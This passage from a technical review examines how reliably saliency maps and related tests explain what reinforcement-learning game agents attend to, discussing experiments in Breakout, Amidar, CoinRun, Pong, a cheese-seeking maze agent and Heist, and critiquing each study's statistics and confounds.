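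Pandev also does not say whether the different agents' maps come from the same frames. An agent that gets further through a level sees more platforms and enemies, and its maps may highlight more objects for that reason alone. DQN estimates rewards while PPO produces action probabilities, and Pandev does not specify which output each map explains. If the software divided each map by its own maximum, a weak, noisy map from an agent that had learned little would look as bright as a strong one. DQN's rewards were low throughout training, so this scaling could explain its diffuse maps.

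The coverage figures don't settle the question either, because they have no error bars and the paper gives no formula for them. The paper calls DQN's saliency "narrower" in the introduction but broad in the results, and DQN's lower coverage fits only the first description. High coverage is also not obviously a sign of good focus, since a map that is equally bright everywhere covers the whole frame.

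The amount of training is another concern. Each agent played 10 levels for 1 million time steps, whereas the 2020 network trained for about 2 billion. When the 2020 researchers trained networks on only 100 levels, the networks completed just 62% and 64% of new ones. The features of one such network focused on irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how long each level takes. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features of such networks interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for networks trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers call these subjective ratings illustrative. Still, an agent trained on 10 levels could easily use a platform edge to locate itself in a memorised level.

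The published maps of ICM and DQN do look different, and ICM's maps changed during training. The architecture stayed the same, so it alone can't explain that change. But the maps do not establish that ICM learned to rely on platform edges or collectibles.

### Attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues avoid several of these problems by replacing the inspection of single heatmaps with a number for each object. They label the pixels of every object in a set of frames and add up the attribution within each label. With LRP, the attention profile of an object $o$ is

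$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $P_o$ contains the object's pixels and $S$ contains the most relevant units in the last hidden layer, enough to account for 90% of the total relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit. The study reports the profile as each object's share of the attribution.

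The set consists of 50 inputs of four consecutive frames each. The researchers drew them from the play of 10 untrained and 10 trained agents, and kept only inputs in which all the objects were present and none overlapped. They repeatedly computed the profile on this same set as each new agent learned, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights.

Their clearest result comes from Breakout. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, all with the same network architecture up to the output layer. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and the related QR-DQN had about 60% of their attribution on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. PPO, A2C and QR-DQN reached similar scores of around 400, so a reader could not have seen this difference from the scores alone.

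A statistical test confirmed that profiles were more alike within an algorithm than between algorithms. The result for Breakout was 0.90, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. These behavioural results support the profiles.

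One possible cause is the replay buffer, where DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences to train on repeatedly. With a larger buffer, the share of attribution on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably not the whole explanation.

Comparing agents with the same architecture on the same frames cancels much of the effect of architectural bias and of an object's size, colour and edges. The main patterns also held for the other three saliency methods. In a version of Pong with two balls, swapping the balls' colours did not change which ball received more attribution.

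Comparisons between objects within one agent are less reliable. In another set of Pong experiments, doubling the size of the ball substantially increased its attribution even before training. An object's share can also rise without any change in its own attribution, because the profile leaves out the background and gives each labelled object's attribution as a percentage of their total. If the bricks' attribution stays at 30 while the other objects' combined attribution falls from 70 to 20, the bricks' share rises from 30% to 60%.

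The study controls for some confounds but not for position. The bricks in Breakout always occupy the same band near the top of the frame, and the study labels static objects by their fixed position, so a network that gives weight to the bricks would have the same profile as one that gives weight to the band. Separating the two would require moving the bricks rather than recolouring them, because a network with large weights on the band would react strongly to any change of colour there.

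Nearby objects can also receive each other's attribution. In Pong, the other three methods gave more weight than LRP to the display of the agent's score. The researchers suggest that when the agent's paddle is close to the top wall, its attribution may spill over onto the score.

All the Atari and Pong experiments use a fixed view. In an agent-centred game, the label for the agent would cover nearly the same pixels in every frame, so the profile would give the sum of the agent's and the centre's contributions. For two agents with contributions $a_1, c_1$ and $a_2, c_2$, comparing raw totals gives

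$$(a_1 + c_1) - (a_2 + c_2) = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_1 - c_2)$$

Comparing two agents cancels the centre's contribution if it comes only from the architecture and is the same for both. If the agents have learned different weights for the centre, that difference remains and would appear in the profile as an effect of the agent's image. Comparing one agent before and after training has the same limitation.

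One experiment varied position during training, in a task where a simulated arm has to press the button that matches the colour on a screen. If the buttons always stayed in the same place, the agent could use its sense of the arm's posture to reach them without looking at them. Agents trained with the buttons moved at random by 10 centimetres had significantly more attribution on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (ten agents in each group, p = 0.009).

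This result suggests that an agent has less need to see something whose location never changes. The network never has to find a figure that is always in the middle of the frame, though the figure's pose may still be useful. The evidence is not strong. The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average and the others 76.4, so the groups differed in how well they had learned the task as well as in whether the buttons moved. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

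## Tests that move, remove or swap things in the game

Altering a game after training gives stronger evidence than ordinary play, because the experimenter can move a coin, freeze an opponent or change a number on the screen, then compare the same network's saliency maps and actions before and after. Most published tests of this kind use games with a fixed view, where the agent appears in many parts of the frame. They provide little direct evidence about the frame centre, but they can test whether an object's brightness on the map depends on what the object is, where it is in the frame or how close it is to the agent.

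### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the papers. All 46 were based on reading bright areas as a sign of what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

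One of the three concerned Ms. Pac-Man, where the maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions. To test this, the researchers added a pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training. The agent repeated its old actions and did not collect the pellet. This is a good test because an agent that had learned to collect pellets would have taken the extra one.

Other claims were too vague to test. One paper said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict this. Atrey and colleagues recommend that such claims specify which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. For Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there.

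The next step is to change the game but keep the feature that the agent is claimed to respond to. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel moved further to the left should be about as salient as the original. The experimenter draws the altered frame, computes the map again and averages the saliency in a box around the object.

Atrey and colleagues change the state of the game and then render the frame from that state. They use Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which the user can set the position of every object. Blurring a patch of the frame or covering it with a grey square instead produces an image that the game would never render, and the network's response to that image may not reflect how the network plays.

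Changing the game state can accidentally alter other relevant things. The paper warns about such "fat-hand" interventions, a term from causal modelling. Its example is teleporting the agent, which can separate the agent's image from the centre of the frame but also changes the agent's distance from every wall and enemy. A difference between the two maps could therefore come from any of these changes. Shifting the crop avoids this problem but changes what is visible at the edges.

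### The tunnel on the other side

In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found a value map that was bright where the agent was about to tunnel through the bricks, and the idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels became popular. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, took a frame in which the tunnel was salient and slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient as the bricks moved left and more salient as they moved right.

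The paddle was on the right in that frame, so the tunnel's distance from the paddle could have been the reason. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left too, and separately tried mirroring all three. Neither change restored the original pattern. They conclude that tunnels and saliency are confounded by location, or at least that both depend heavily on it.

So even in a fixed view, an object's brightness on the saliency map can depend on where it is in the frame. In the earlier table of four readings, this is an interaction between object and location. It is not surprising in a network with a dense layer, especially if the agent usually digs its tunnels in the same place.

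The experiment is less informative about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured only saliency and not where the agent sends the ball. An agent could steer the ball equally well towards two tunnels that differ in brightness on the saliency map. Recording the ball's path after each change would have directly tested whether the agent aims at tunnels.

### A score display that stays bright

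In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. The agent's saliency maps almost always highlighted the player's figure, and often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. The score may be salient because Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that has memorised a route could use the score to tell how far along the route it is.

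To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number, in four ways:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- they replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- they fixed it for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200;
- they started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every time step.

The experiment used 50 samples of 1,000 time steps. The agent collected less reward when the display was altered, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the alteration. But under all four alterations, the saliency of the display followed nearly the same pattern over time as it had originally. For saliency maps made by covering a whole object with the background colour, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

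Even these weak correlations may be too high, because when an agent died early, the researchers set the saliency to zero and kept the last reward for the remaining time steps. An early death would therefore lower both reward and saliency below their original levels, whatever the map had shown before. The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

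This result partly supports the maps. The score display was bright in them, which suggested that the score affects the agent, and changing the score did harm the agent's play. But the display was about equally bright for different numbers, even when some harmed play more than others, so the map did not show how the agent used them. The display also stayed in place, so the test could not separate the effect of the digits from the effect of their location.

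### Are nearby enemies brighter?

The third experiment tests whether enemies in Amidar are more salient when they are close to the player. Atrey and colleagues had this impression while watching the maps, and an agent that avoids collisions might well produce such a pattern.

They first measured it in 1,000 frames of recorded play, using the distance between the player and each of the five enemies. Then they took salient enemies, moved them closer to the player or further away, and computed the maps again. A proximity effect would give negative correlations between distance and saliency:

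| Enemy | Object hidden, recorded play | Object hidden, enemy moved | Blur, recorded play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, because the paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, which is too high for such a strong correlation over 1,000 frames. If so, only enemy 4 shows a clear proximity effect in recorded play when the map is made by hiding whole objects. The effect disappears when the experimenters move the enemy themselves.

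The paper reports no substantial correlation for any of its methods, but this understates the results for the blur maps. In recorded play, all five of their correlations are negative with very small p-values, though even the strongest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in saliency.

Moving the enemies removes most of this pattern too. The exception is enemy 1, with a correlation of −0.126 (p = 0.01). This correlation could be a small proximity effect or a side effect of blurring, because a blur centred on an enemy next to the player also blurs the player. A correlation in recorded play can also arise if enemies tend to come close in one part of the board and the network gives that part more weight.

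The experiment makes a strong proximity effect unlikely for this agent, but it could easily have missed a weak one. The correlations and p-values imply only about 110 to 160 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, and in samples of that size a correlation weaker than about 0.17 would usually not be significant. A straight-line fit also poorly describes an effect that exists only within a step or two of the player, because the many larger distances, where distance has no influence on saliency, would flatten the slope.

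Amidar may also be an unusually poor game for testing whether agents attend to nearby enemies. If the agent has memorised a safe route through a deterministic game, it has little need to watch the enemies. In CoinRun, every level is new, so a saw one step ahead gives the agent information it can't have memorised. The Amidar result is therefore weak evidence about proximity effects in Procgen, though it is still a reason to be wary of impressions formed from a few saliency maps.

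### Exploring and explaining

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". In their view, researchers can use a bright patch to form a hypothesis about what the agent has learned, but they need a separate experiment to test it.

That conclusion applies to maps on their own. According to the paper, experiments can support explanations drawn from maps, and its own experiments use maps as measurements. Comparing a tunnel's saliency in two places is more informative than the original map because the experimenter knows what changed. Combining maps with an experiment worked in Beylier and colleagues' study, where the agents with the most attribution on the bricks were the ones that lost their reward when the bricks were recoloured.

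A controlled comparison still has the weaknesses of the saliency method it uses, so it is safer to record the agent's outputs and behaviour as well, as in the CoinRun experiments with a moved coin.

### A coin away from the end of the level

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always next to the wall that ends the level, so an agent that has learned to get the coin would behave the same way as one that has only learned to reach the end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 ordinary levels and then put the coin in random places the agent could reach.

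The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into it by accident, and otherwise continued to the end of the level. The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test.

This behaviour comes from the policy. To study the value function, Koch and colleagues compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The design resembles the table of four readings, but it varies the stage of the level instead of the position in the frame. It needs no attribution formula. Because it compares averages, the coin could still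 raise the value in some frames and lower it in others.

They also drew gradient maps of the value. These highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and highlighted the coin, enemies and saws only occasionally. They used only the size of the attribution because its sign was hard to interpret, with saws sometimes appearing to raise the value. They say the maps alone suggest that the wall is more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

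That caution is justified because they divided each map by its own largest value and then blurred it, which makes brightness hard to compare between frames. A wall is also much larger than a coin, so after blurring it could look brighter even if the gradients at each pixel were similar. The comparison of average values is better evidence that the coin hardly matters.

Another experiment made the end wall permeable. If the agent acted on its own value function, it should stop at the wall, where the value is highest. But in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, then fell.

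The policy therefore seems to have learned to move right, while the value function responds to the agent reaching the wall. Someone who saw a bright wall in the value map might conclude that the agent is trying to reach it, and would then wrongly predict what the agent does next. Policy maps and value maps need separate tests even when the two outputs share most of the network, as they do here.

The wall also moves towards the middle of the frame as the agent approaches, so these experiments can't separate the effect of its closeness to the agent from that of its closeness to the centre. Shifting the crop would separate the two effects.

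### Attribution to the moved coin

The team also applied the tools from the 2020 CoinRun study to levels with moved coins. The published CoinRun interface had shown positive value attribution on the coin in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels the coin generally received none. The feature that had seemed to detect coins was also gone. Several features responded to coins, but only together with other things, such as saws or coloured ground.

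When the team ran the 2020 network on the altered levels, it went past the moved coins to the end, just as their own agent did. The network may have recognised the coin only by its place at the end of the level, but one of the 2020 researchers pointed out several problems with the attribution analysis.

First, the network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. The altered frames therefore differed from the training frames in both the coin's position and the missing squares, and the missing squares alone could have changed the network's activity. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change a fat-hand intervention. A fair comparison would use moved and unmoved coins in the same version of the game.

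The second problem is that the analysis chose its features on the altered levels. Like the 2020 study, it reduced the hidden layer to a few important directions, but a coin direction might still exist and receive some attribution on the altered levels, yet be too weak to be selected. Choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered levels would avoid this.

Third, even a real drop in attribution would not reveal which part of the network had changed its response. The attribution is the feature's activity times an average gradient. Suppose the coin feature has an activity of 4 and an average gradient of 0.5 in ordinary levels, so its attribution is 2. It could fall to 0.5 in either of two ways:

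$$1 \times 0.5 = 0.5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 4 \times 0.125 = 0.5$$

In the first case the early layers detect the coin less strongly. In the second they detect it as well as before, but the later layers use it less. The researcher expected a mixture of both. Recording the activity and the gradient separately would show how much each contributes, both here and for any other map that multiplies the two.

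The example patches for the new features can also mislead, because they show only what activates a feature most strongly. If a feature responds mainly to platforms and slightly to coins, nearly all of its strongest examples may show a coin on a platform, even though the feature usually responds to platforms without coins.

These objections weaken the claim that the network stopped detecting the coin when it moved, but they don't affect the behavioural result or the comparison of average values in the team's own agent. The simplest improvement would be to use paired frames from the original game, with the coin in two different places and the velocity squares unchanged.

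### Replacing the cheese signal in a maze agent

The same project's Maze agent allows a cleaner test because its view is fixed. The agent, a mouse, was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for where the network holds the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive numbers in 11 of these channels visibly moved with it.

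A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from another maze, where the cheese was either in the same place or somewhere else. They looked at the decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top right corner.

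Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from another maze changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The other maze had different walls in both cases, so any disturbance from this should affect both percentages. The difference between them is therefore good evidence that the mouse's choices depend on the cheese location these channels carry. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information about the maze.

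As a further control, the researchers replaced 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they averaged the change in the action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the location changed. The difference is small, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than one would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location. They also chose the channels by eye, which may have favoured channels with a large influence of any kind.

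Changing a single number out of the layer's 32,768 could also redirect the mouse. Setting one position in channel 55 to a large positive value often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. The same edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

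*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier post about the project, also used paired frames. It describes running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations as the mouse moved through the maze made it ignore the cheese most of the time. The same difference also worked in another maze with the cheese in the same place, but it usually failed in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The signal that the cheese produces is therefore tied to a location in the frame.

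### Why the distance regression is weaker evidence

Mini and colleagues also asked when the mouse chooses the cheese. They suspected that the choice depends on both the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it. Walls can make cheese that looks close take many steps to reach, so an effect of straight-line distance would be an effect of proximity in the picture.

The researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the mouse had to choose between cheese and corner, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether it reached the cheese. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The coefficients were −1.405 for the distance from the cheese to the top right corner, −0.577 for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.516 for the straight-line distance from that square to the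 cheese. They interpret the last coefficient as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

The regression cannot establish this, because nobody set the distances independently of the rest of the maze. Mazes with a large straight-line distance also tend to have longer paths, and may differ in the number of turns or where the cheese lies in the frame. A regression can adjust only for the features that researchers include, in the form they include them, so other differences between the mazes can still affect the coefficient. In the replacement test, the experimenters chose which cheese location to insert while the maze on the screen stayed the same, so no difference between mazes could explain the gap.

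The straight-line coefficient is also unstable. When the researchers included six distances at once, it was +0.523 instead of −0.516, although they report that its sign never changed across 2,000 repetitions. One of the two tables may contain an error. In regressions for 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the coefficient was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one. For the earlier post, the researchers had fitted a slightly different model. Its coefficient for the distance from the decision square to the corner had the opposite sign to the one they expected, and they wrote that they did not fully understand why.

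Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, so the number of steps and the remaining distance carry nearly all the same information. Mini and colleagues are more confident about the effect of the number of steps. They show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths, and the mouse was far less likely to pursue the cheese along the longer path. The matching test for a visual proximity effect would keep the number of steps fixed and fold the corridor so that the cheese is closer in the picture. This would require custom mazes, such as the hand-built Heist levels in the next section.

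### The opponent's paddle and other unintended cues

A saliency map can highlight all the right objects even when the agent uses them in the wrong way. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is controlled by the computer and follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that PPO agents used the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was, even though their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play.

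HackAtari is a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games, built to test agents for such habits. The games' original code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the player hits it back. The ball moves as before, and the opponent should be easier to beat.

Some of the changes bear directly on an object's appearance or position. The scores before and after each change were:

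| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Boxing: player and opponent swap places | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | not tested |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

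In ordinary Pong, the positions of the ball and the opponent are almost collinear, much as those of the agent and the frame centre are in CoinRun. Freezing the opponent separates them. When it was frozen, the DQN and PPO agents went from winning easily to losing badly, on a scale of −21 to 21. IMPALA, which combines a different training method with a more complex network, dropped by only a few points.

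One PPO agent received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, which gave it the ball's exact location at all times. Its score still fell from 19 to −20, so poor visual perception does not explain the failure.

Results from human players suggest that the changes don't simply make the games harder. Delfosse and colleagues tested 128 people on 15 games, with one altered version of each, and average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of them. The comparison is less convincing for Pong, because people scored only −15 on the original version, had more practice by the time they played the altered one, and improved by an amount well within the uncertainty. The way the change works is better evidence that it made Pong easier.

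The Boxing results are more relevant to the agent's own image. Recolouring the player's figure brought all three image-based agents down to about the score of random play, although the figure's shape and movements stayed the same. PPO agents that received masks of the objects' positions still scored about 95, so the recoloured game was still playable. The image-based agents evidently depend on the appearance of their own figure. However, the image-based PPO agents receive greyscale frames, in which a red figure may have been hard to tell from the ring. If so, the test was close to removing the figure.

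Swapping the two boxers changes where the figure appears but not how it looks. DQN and PPO lost about half their score after the swap, and IMPALA lost nothing. For DQN and PPO, the figure's place in the frame or its side relative to the opponent must also matter, but the swap changes both. Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels isolates location better, because it hardly affects how one should play. DQN lost almost 90% of its score after that shift, while the losses for PPO and IMPALA could have been due to chance.

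## Tests on constructed images and levels

Constructed inputs let the experimenter control everything in the frame, whereas in an altered game the original rules still determine most of it. The experimenter can therefore separate things that always occur together in play, such as the agent's figure and the centre of the frame. In some designs, the experimenter also trains the network on constructed data and so knows which objects its output should depend on.

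*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined a network that predicts reward instead of playing. In a simple grid game, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The network received the images before and after each move. Only the earlier image shows where the goal was, but the gradient maps were bright almost entirely on the later one. The researchers guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 whenever no goal was visible.

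They then made frames by hand. When they deleted the goal, the network's output was close to 1 instead of 0. When there were two goals and the agent covered one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, the output was negative. The guess came from the saliency map, but confirming it required frames that never occur in the game.

### Networks with a known rule

For most networks nobody knows what the correct saliency map would look like, so Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, choose rules themselves and train classifiers to follow them. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as a Procgen frame. A letter (A or B), a large box 10 pixels wide and a small box 4 pixels wide appear in white at random places on a black background. Any of the three can be absent, which gives 12 combinations.

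The label depends on these objects through one of seven rules. Two are simple, such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". The other five involve several objects. One of them is:

- if the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it;
- if the large box is absent, the label is 0 for A and 1 for B.

After training, the researchers tested each network on new images from every combination. Some combinations differ in only one object, so high accuracy on all of them is good evidence that the network follows the rule. Accuracy was near 100% for most combinations and at least 90% for the rest.

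They then measured what share of each map's attribution fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Under the complex rules, most averages were below half. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination for any complex rule. Integrated gradients maps highlighted essentially all the objects whichever rule the network had learned, so a reader could not have worked out the rule from them.

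The black background makes the good results look better than they are. Gradient times input gives black pixels no attribution, so in an image that contains only the large box, all of the attribution falls on the box even if the network is untrained. The large box also benefits from its size. If both boxes are solid white and every white pixel gets equal attribution, the large box receives 86% of the total because it has 100 of the 116 white pixels. A map of random numbers, one of the benchmark's baselines, would give it only about 2% because it also covers the background, so an untrained network would be a fairer baseline.

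Still, size and brightness can't explain all the attribution results. One version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, succeeded on all the combinations tested under both simple rules. For an image with a letter and a large box, it therefore put most of the attribution on the box for one network and on the letter for the other. Both networks received the same kind of image, so the difference must come from what they had learned.

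The correct map can also be unclear even when the rule is known. Under the complex rule above, an image with the large box and the letter A has the label 0. Removing the box leaves the label at 0, because A also gives 0, and removing the letter leaves it at 0 too. Under the benchmark, the map should highlight the box, which comes first in the rule, but a map of the effects of removing single objects could correctly be blank. The correct map is clearer with the letter B, because removing the box changes the label to 1 and removing the letter changes nothing. In this case, 13 of 15 methods had their lowest score for this rule, and most put more attribution on the letter than on the box.

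When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores dropped further. In its worst combination, each method scored far below half, even under the simple rules. A saliency method that works on Procgen's plain backgrounds may therefore fail on its painted ones.

SMERF's scores compare combinations of objects, not positions in the frame. Because SMERF places objects at random, one could easily compare positions too, by plotting the attribution to the same box against its distance from the centre. Random placement also means that training did not reward a preference for the centre, so any slope in the plot would probably come from the architecture or the saliency method.

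### Information or visible structure

All the objects in SMERF are equally white, but in most games the agent's figure is detailed and stands out from its surroundings, which alone might make it bright on a saliency map. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attribution follows what is informative or merely what is visible.

The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark covered a fixed area near the top of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each animal and carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks in training. They then made two versions of each test image, with and without the watermark, and computed saliency maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and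 two versions of LRP.

The networks in the first setting used the watermark. They scored 92 at ranking dogs above cats on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). If attribution followed information, the watermark should have received much more attribution in these networks than in the others.

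They did not. In all three settings, pixels in the watermark area received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter, which uses no network, gave a similar pattern. Varying the watermark's position gave equivalent results.

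The study also reversed how the images store colour, so that bright pixels had low values. The networks learned the task equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the attribution to its area instead of raising it, and with integrated gradients it did so in two of the three settings. One would expect this of methods that multiply a gradient by a stored pixel value or by its distance from a baseline. The other two methods still gave the watermark more attribution, perhaps because they respond more to edges.

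A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For four of the five methods, brighter images had more attribution on the lightness channel and darker ones had less, whether or not brightness had predicted the label in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on visible structure. I find this convincing as a warning about these methods but too strong as a general comparison. The percentages depend on how strong each manipulation was. A fainter watermark would have explained less of the variation, and one that perfectly predicted the label might have made the training setting matter more. Uninformative watermarks in the test set also affected networks trained without watermarks, lowering their ranking score from 90 to 87, so some attribution to the watermark was correct. In the second setting, too, a network may need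 to process the watermark to discount it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also discarded the sign of the attributions, which might have distinguished a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" from one that the network discounts.

In an agent-centred game, the agent's figure needs to be compared with a decoy, an object of similar size, contrast and detail that means nothing in the game. If the decoy is as bright on the saliency map as the figure is in the same place, the brightness is little evidence about the agent. Reversing the colours and retraining the network to match would further test methods that use the pixel values.

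### One target swapped in a Heist maze

In 2026, researchers used constructed levels to study an agent trained on Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects up to three keys (blue, green, then red) to open locks on the way to a gem. They measured activations, the numbers inside the network, and did not make saliency maps, but their levels are a good example of how to separate a place from the object in it.

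The first was a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base. The researchers recorded one run and repeated it with the same actions, changing only whether the object at the end of an arm was the gem or one of the three keys. For each channel, they averaged the activity over the frame at every time step, which gave one curve per object. The curves for different objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth, but lay at different heights. The researchers interpret this as a shared code in which the same channels represent every target and the level of activity distinguishes one target from another.

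The actions had to be fixed because an agent choosing its own route might have moved differently for a different key, which would itself have changed the activity. The high correlations are less informative than they look, because the frames differ by only one object, so most of the activity should match. Correlation also ignores the overall height of a curve, so the curves 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7 have a correlation of 1. The gap between the curves is the evidence for a code that distinguishes the targets. A run with nothing at the end of the arm would have shown how much of the activity came from having any object there.

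The second level was a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each of its four arms. The agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. In many channels, activity was strongly negative at places the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero once it had collected the object there. When the researchers set the activity to zero in three of the arms without changing the maze, the agent went to the remaining arm in all of their tests.

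To test whether the effect depended on the objects, they shuffled the keys and the gem among the arms. Zeroing the activity in a region still made the agent avoid that direction, whatever object was there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time. If the edit had only disabled the network's response to one object, such as the blue key, its effect would have depended on which arm held that object.

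The shuffle shows that the effect doesn't depend on the type of object, but not that the network marks places independently of objects. Setting a region's activity to zero may also erase the signal that any object is there, so the agent may fail to fetch a key because it can no longer detect it. A more decisive test would be to copy the negative activity from an arm with a key into an empty arm and see whether the agent goes there. The findings also come mostly from one saved version of one small network.

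The 2020 CoinRun study applied integrated gradients to hidden layers with zero activity as the baseline, assuming that zero is neutral. In the Heist agent, zero activity in these channels seems to mean that nothing is left to collect. Attributions from a zero baseline would then measure the difference between having items left to collect and having none. This may be useful, but the baseline would not represent an absence of information.

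### A protocol for an agent-centred game

The same approach could separate the explanations of a bright centre in CoinRun. The experimenter needs a program that can draw the game's objects anywhere in a 64 by 64 frame, and the following sets of frames:

- an empty frame;
- the agent's figure alone at the centre;
- the figure alone at other places;
- a saw alone, and a decoy alone, at the centre and at the same other places;
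- the figure and a saw together, at varied distances from each other and from the centre.

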